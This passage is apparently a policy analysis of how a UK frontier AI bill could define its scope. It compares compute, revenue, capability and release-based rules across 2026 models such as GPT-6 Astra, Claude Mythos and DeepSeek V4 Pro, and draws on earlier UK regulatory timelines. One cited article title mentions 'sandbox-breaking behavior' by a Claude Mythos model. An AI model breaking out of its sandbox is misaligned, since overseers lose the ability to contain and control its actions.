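Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and this part came into force on 1 January 2025. The CMA opened its investigation into Google's search business on 14 January and designated Google on 10 October. A second investigation, into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, ran from 23 January to 22 October. Each investigation took almost the full nine months allowed. The first designation came more than 16 months after the Act passed, and the CMA did not consult on its first conduct rules for Google search until January 2026.

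An investigation that can take nine months is far too slow if it starts only when a model is released. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release the next version in October. If a regulator had opened an investigation on the day Astra's release began, the deadline would have been June 2027. The procedure could work for a frontier AI bill only if the regulator named companies in advance and the designation covered all their later models.

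Designation could also be much quicker for AI companies. The CMA has to predict how a market will develop over five years, which requires economists and a great deal of evidence. An AI regulator would mainly have to establish how much a company spends and what it has trained, so a month might be enough, including two weeks for the company to reply.

The search case also shows that naming a company does not settle which of its products the law covers. The CMA included the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results but left out the Gemini assistant, and promised to keep that decision under review. An AI regulator would similarly have to distinguish a developer's frontier models from its other products.

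### How the Online Safety Act sets its categories

The Online Safety Act 2023 places extra duties on three categories of service. The thresholds for these categories, including numbers of users, are set in regulations rather than in the Act. Schedule 11 requires Ofcom to do research and advise the technology secretary, who then makes the regulations. If they differ materially from Ofcom's advice, the minister must publish the reasons. Ofcom then works out which services meet the thresholds and lists them in a public register.

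The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, and Ofcom published its advice in March 2024. The government took until 16 December 2024 to put draft regulations before Parliament, and they came into force in late February 2025. Under the regulations, a social media service is in Category 1, which has the most duties, if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK. The threshold falls to 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's posts.

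So the thresholds alone took 16 months, most of that time in government after Ofcom had given its advice. Ofcom had planned to publish the register in the summer of 2025 but postponed it to July 2026, partly because of a legal challenge from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation feared that the regulations would put Wikipedia in the same category as the largest social networks. The High Court rejected the challenge in August 2025, before Ofcom had decided whether Wikipedia was in that category.

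If a frontier AI Act became law in June 2028 and its thresholds took equally long to set, it would not cover any model released before October 2029. Ministers could avoid most of the delay by publishing draft regulations alongside the bill.

### How much the Act should leave out

The Tony Blair Institute recommended in September 2024 that technical details, including thresholds, largely stay out of the Act. It expected Britain to need "dynamic composite thresholds" that combine several imperfect measures, such as compute and training cost. Nobody yet knew how to define or update these, so it thought it premature to fix them in statute. But it wanted the bill to define terms such as "frontier AI" clearly, and its first version to cover only well-resourced developers.

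Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though the institute says they did not necessarily endorse every point. Those companies have an interest in rules that can change after consultation. The argument is still a good one when applied to numbers, because they go out of date.

The institute modelled its proposal on the Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024. The Act sets out in words what a self-driving vehicle must be able to do and leaves the detailed requirements to ministers. It also shows that this method can be slow, since the government did not plan to have the full system running until the second half of 2027.

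*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a "flexible, principles-based regulator" for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator tells companies what to achieve and lets them decide how. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires firms to conduct their business with due skill, care and diligence. This approach has clear advantages over a long list of prescribed tests when safety methods change every few months.

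Principles are much less useful for deciding who is covered. A financial firm can look up which activities need authorisation in a detailed list, and the broad principles apply once it is authorised. If a frontier AI bill covered "developers whose models could cause serious harm", OpenAI would know that it was covered, but a company with 80 employees and a good model for chemistry would not know whether it was. It might pay for months of unnecessary testing, or release the model and find out later that it had broken the law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists both among the drawbacks of an uncertain definition, along with more litigation and weaker protection for the public.

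If duties begin at release, the main reason not to rely solely on a list of companies named by ministers is that a new developer's first model would reach the public without any legal duties, unless officials had noticed the company in time. With a definition that companies can apply themselves, a new developer knows that it must notify the regulator even if nobody in government has heard of it.

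The two approaches can work together. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how an Act can set a basic definition and let an agency issue a more detailed one. A definition in the Act has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, while the agency has more expertise and can act faster. New York has moved in this direction by giving a new state office power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

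In Britain, the Act could state a company test and a compute threshold that apply from the first day. Ministers could change the figures by regulations, and the regulator could designate a smaller developer if it had evidence that a model was dangerous. It would be better if the regulator chose the names rather than a minister, because a minister who had to name an American company might be thinking about a trade negotiation, and the company would suspect this even if it were untrue.

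### What Parliament gives up

If ministers decide the scope, MPs vote for a bill without knowing whom it will cover. They might approve it believing that it applies to six companies, and regulations could later extend it to sixty. Ministers could also narrow it. While the Online Safety Bill was in Parliament, peers worried about small websites that encourage suicide or self-harm, and the final text allowed ministers to put a small but risky service in the top category. The regulations still require services in that category to have at least 7 million users. When the regulations reached the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones moved a motion regretting that they left out small, high-risk platforms, but peers could not change the threshold.

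Ministers may also never use a power they are given. Parliament passed compulsory age checks for online pornography in the Digital Economy Act 2017, but the government abandoned them in 2019 without bringing them into force. A frontier AI Act that applied only to companies named in regulations would have no effect until a minister named one, and the developers or the White House could press for delay. SB 1047 guarded against such inaction. The compute threshold in the bill would have continued to apply if the state agency had not set a new one by 2027.

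Consultation reduces the loss because ministers have to show their reasoning before they decide. The bill could require the regulator to publish its advice, with an estimate of how many companies and models each option would cover. It could also require ministers to explain any departure from that advice, as the Online Safety Act does. The public would need a real chance to respond, because if only developers responded, the consultation would mostly record what they wanted.

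A review date deals with the risk that nobody updates the thresholds. The bill could give ministers three months to reply to the regulator's yearly review of them. A stricter version would make each set of thresholds expire after three years unless both Houses renewed it. If a set expired, the thresholds in the Act should apply again. Otherwise, every developer could be freed from its duties just because Parliament was too busy to vote on renewal.

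An affirmative vote guarantees a debate but is a limited check on ministers. The debate is often short, a government with a majority nearly always wins, and by 2025 the Commons had not rejected a set of regulations for more than forty years. Parliament would keep more control if the Act limited what ministers could change. For example, ministers could set the revenue threshold anywhere between £250 million and £1 billion but need a new Act to go outside that range.

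Ministers may have to extend the law within days, for example if a new technique lets small developers build dangerous models. British law has a procedure for this, which ministers used repeatedly during the Covid-19 pandemic. The regulations take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within a set period, which was generally 28 days for the pandemic rules. A frontier AI Act with the same procedure would let ministers stop a release immediately, but they would have to justify doing so to Parliament within a month.

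## Which models each definition would cover

A fair way to compare the definitions is to apply them all to the same models. The comparison uses six simple rules:

- Rule A covers any general-purpose model released in the UK.
- Rule B covers a model that meets rule A and took at least 10^25 FLOP to train.
- Rule C raises that threshold to 10^26 FLOP.
- Rule D covers a model that meets rule A and has a dangerous-capability finding against it.
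- Rule E covers a model that meets rule A and comes from a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.
- Rule F keeps rule C's threshold but applies from internal deployment as well as release.

Under these rules, a model counts as released in the UK once a single British customer can use it, even if that customer is a chosen partner. Access for a testing body such as AISI does not count. Training compute includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but only the operations the developer itself used. A dangerous-capability finding is a conclusion by the developer or an official tester that the model, without its customer safeguards, can give serious help with a named harm. Revenue includes affiliates' revenue. Rule F applies to internal deployment anywhere in the world if the company also supplies models in Britain, because hardly any frontier developer does its main work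 in Britain.

### The models

Nine of the eleven cases are real models. The other two are invented examples of common types: a small company's protein-design model, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that a five-person British firm has fine-tuned on a billion tokens of legal documents. The table shows each real model as it was in its first weeks.

| Model | Release and form of access | Training compute (FLOP) | Finding of dangerous ability | Revenue above $500 million |
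|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | From 3 September 2026; chat product, API and cloud | Undisclosed | Critical in cybersecurity | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | None; shelved on 28 September 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From April 2026; chosen partners | Undisclosed | Finds serious software flaws unaided | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | From 1 September 2026; chosen organisations, and everyone else as Fable 5.1 | Undisclosed | High-risk abilities in biology and cybersecurity | Yes |
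| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | From September 2026; general | Undisclosed | Unknown | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 September 2026; restricted at first | Undisclosed | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | On general sale (assumed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | From 24 April 2026; open weights and API | About 9.7 × 10^24, before later stages | None in its model card | Unknown |
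| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | From September 2026; open weights | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Protein model (invented) | Open weights | Below 10^25 | None | No |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 Pro (invented) | API | About 2.9 × 10^20 by the firm itself | None | No |

Mythos 5.1 is on the list because its release was unusual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards in Fable. Fable went on general release, but AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos.

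Models released since then would not change the results much. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to paying ChatGPT users and through its API. Both reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), so GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same results as GPT-6 Astra. On 9 November, Anthropic replaced its pair of models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model.

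### The results

| Model | A: any release | B: 10^25 | C: 10^26 | D: finding | E: revenue | F: 10^26, with internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Covered | Covered | Cannot be told | Covered | Covered | Cannot be told |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Cannot be told |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
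| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Covered | Covered | Cannot be told | Covered | Covered | Cannot be told |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Covered | Covered | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Covered | Cannot be told |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| Mistral Large 4 | Covered | Cannot be told | Not covered | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Not covered |
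| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Covered | Cannot be told | Not covered | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Not covered |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Covered | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Covered | Cannot be told |
| Protein model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 Pro | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

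Of the 66 cells, 16 are marked "covered", 20 "not covered" and 30 "cannot be told", which means that public data do not show whether the definition covers the model.

### Cells that depend on a judgement

GPT-6 Astra almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI trained it on over 100,000 chips in Texas. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the whole site would reach 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in 29. A month is not long for training a flagship model, so rule C probably covers Astra too. But the length of the run is unknown, and OpenAI may have used some of the chips for other work. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5, but its estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 6.4 × 10^25, so GPT-6 could exceed that and still fall below 10^26.

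Anthropic's models are harder still to classify. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the parameter count, architecture and training data among the details Anthropic has not disclosed. Epoch AI estimated that the much older Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but called the figure speculative and gave a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was 1.6 × 10^25. It would be very surprising if Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1 had taken less compute than Claude 3 Opus, so the table lists both as covered by rule B and leaves rule C open.

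DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to rule B's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, that comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. This figure leaves out reinforcement learning, and about 760 billion tokens of it would make up the difference. The formula also omits the computation used to compare distant parts of a long text, and DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens. Only DeepSeek has the full total, but rule B probably covers the model.

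Mistral Large 4 has the same number of active parameters as DeepSeek's model, so it would cross rule B's threshold at about the same number of training tokens. Mistral hasn't published its token total, which could easily fall on either side of that number. It is much clearer that rule C would not cover the model, because Mistral would have needed roughly ten times as many tokens as DeepSeek used to reach that threshold.

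Whether Mythos Preview was released in the UK depends on whether any of Anthropic's partners were British. By early June the partners came from more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Britain was probably one of them, but the number of countries doesn't prove it. It is also unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon was released in the UK. The Indian Express reports that AISI was testing it in October, but that testing doesn't count as a release.

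Opus 5.5 is a borderline case under rule D. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities its models could find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. If Mythos 5.2's abilities are dangerous enough to restrict to approved users, those of Opus 5.5 must be nearly as dangerous. But a benchmark score alone would not settle whether the rule covers a model, because someone would still have to decide what level of ability counts as dangerous.

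Rule E covers Xiaomi because it sells phones. Whether the rule covers DeepSeek may depend on High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also controls. If the fund counts as an affiliate, its income would be added to whatever DeepSeek earns from AI.

### Which rule comes closest to a handful

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names five companies as the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. These five are a reasonable approximation of Labour's "handful of companies".

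Rule A covers far more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were likely to be above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Rule A has no lower limit, so it would also cover models below that level, and it would treat the five-person law firm supplier the same way as OpenAI.

Rule B is much narrower but still too wide. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers. These were the five largest developers, Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance, the Chinese start-up Zhipu, the American start-up Inflection and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold. The number of developers has very likely grown since then, because computing has become cheaper.

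Rule C comes closest, though the evidence is limited. Only two models on the 2025 list, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. A copy of Epoch AI's summary from July 2026 lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates therefore clearly put SpaceXAI above the threshold, and probably Anthropic too. OpenAI, Google and Meta are likely above it, but this is unproven. None of the eleven cases in the table can be shown to meet rule C.

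Coverage will not stay this narrow. Epoch's median projection was about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning used a different method and reached a similar median of 24 by the end of 2026. Epoch counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because they share a first training run, so a bill that treated major updates as new releases would produce a higher count.

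Rule E covers all five companies, since each earns far more than $500 million when counted with its affiliates. But it also covers every other large company that releases a general-purpose model, however weak. A supermarket that released a small chat model for recipes would have the same duties as Google. Revenue works better as a second condition. If a model had to meet both rule C and rule E, the bill would still cover the five companies but not the supermarket. California separates its large developers from the rest in roughly this way.

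Rule D gives the shortest list on present evidence. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published findings that clearly qualify, partly because of how openly they test. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026), for example, describes the licence, intended uses and training data but reports no test for dangerous abilities.

### What the narrow rules miss

Rule C can miss a leading company's best model. Epoch believes OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but spent more on developing GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. If Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is right, rule C would not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model of its time, yet testers did not find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

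The same thing could happen within one company's range. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Sol scores less than half a percentage point below GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test and costs about a fifth as much to run on it. A model that is cheaper to run often has fewer active parameters and so takes less compute to train. Rule C could therefore cover Astra and miss Sol, even though OpenAI rates both as Critical in cybersecurity, whereas Rule D would cover both.

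Open-weight models are the largest group that rule C misses. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls below the rule's threshold by a factor of about ten, yet anyone in Britain can download it. NVIDIA hosts a copy that it lists as available worldwide, so a British customer can use the model without dealing with DeepSeek (NVIDIA, 2026). The Commons committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as one of ten gaps, and rule C would not close it.

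Rule B probably covers V4 Pro for now, but DeepSeek's next model shows how quickly that can change. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, the new base model performs on a par with V4 Pro's while using 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. If DeepSeek also trained the new model on 33 trillion tokens, the training took at most 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used to reach this level of performance would then have fallen by about two-thirds between April and September, from almost 10^25 FLOP.

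No rule covers the protein model, because it is not general-purpose. If that condition were removed, rule A would cover it but the compute rules still would not. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Specialised models may also be getting smaller. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, with little human direction, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Without the general-purpose condition, only rule D could cover a dangerous protein model without also covering the thousands of harmless ones.

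Only rule A covers the small firm that fine-tuned DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is too wide, because the firm's training used only about 0.003% of the compute used to train the original model. But if a firm of the same size had trained the model to help with weapons, D is the only other rule that could cover it.

### What only the developer knows

The thirty cells that cannot be determined all depend at least partly on facts that the developer knows and the public does not. Sixteen depend mainly on training compute, eight on who in Britain had access to Mythos Preview or Gemini 4 Argon, four on capability test results, and two on the revenue of Mistral and DeepSeek.

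Outside estimates are unlikely to make the compute cells clearer. Of the 33 estimates on Epoch's list, only nine were high-precision and ten were speculative. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch often works backwards from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate is 10^26, the true figure could therefore easily be 4.5 × 10^25 or 2.2 × 10^26, a range too wide for deciding whether a company has broken the law.

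A regulator could fill in most of the thirty cells by demanding the figures, but the answers would still depend on the developer's honesty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that none of the existing compute regimes has an independent technical way to check that the reported figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Access and revenue are easier to verify, through customer contracts and company audits. This is an advantage of rules A and E that is easy to overlook because they target models poorly.

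### How one change of wording moves a model

If Parliament defined release as making a model available to the public, Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon would move from "cannot be told" to "not covered" under rules A to E, because only selected users had access at first. If Parliament instead counted giving access to any partner anywhere in the world as release, rules A, B and E would cover both models, and rule D would cover Mythos Preview.

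The same choice would change the date for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later, Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could use it only in OpenAI's Work and Codex tools, according to Notebookcheck. Canva, a design software company, had access before the launch, according to Mitchell (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*. OpenAI's deadline for giving AISI the model would have been thirty days before 3 September if Canva's early use counted as evaluation, and earlier if it counted as release.

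Whether rules A to E would cover Mythos 5.1 depends on how the bill defines "model". The table counts Mythos 5.1 as released in Britain because it is the same model as Fable 5.1, which was on general release. If a bill treated each version with its own safeguards as a separate model, those rules would cover only Fable 5.1. That would do little harm if AISI tested Fable with its safeguards off. But if AISI could test only the version on sale, nobody in Britain would have a right to examine the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

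The distinction between the two versions has since become less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, while organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes. But Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans their code for flaws. A bill would have to specify whether those customers have received Mythos or only the product.

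Small changes to the compute rules would also change which models are covered. If rule B counted only the first stage of training, DeepSeek V4 Pro would fall just below the threshold and the cell would become "not covered". If it counted every operation that went into the finished model, whoever performed it, the law firm's supplier could be covered because of the compute DeepSeek had used. The supplier's five people could then have to notify the regulator because DeepSeek had done a few weeks more reinforcement learning than expected.

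Which models Rule D covers depends heavily on the harms the bill names. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. A bill that named only biological and chemical weapons and required a Critical rating would not cover it. If the bill also named the ability to speed up AI development and accepted a High rating, it would cover GPT-6.2 Astra on that ground as well, since InfoCity reports that this is the first public OpenAI model to be rated High for that ability.

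Rule F, which adds internal deployment, changes only one row of the table. GPT-6.1 Astra moves from "not covered" to "cannot be told", because its compute is secret and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff used it for real work or only tested it. Rule F covers the same released models, but its duties start earlier. If Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 FLOP, rule F would have applied once Anthropic's staff began using it for real work, possibly weeks before any partner had it.
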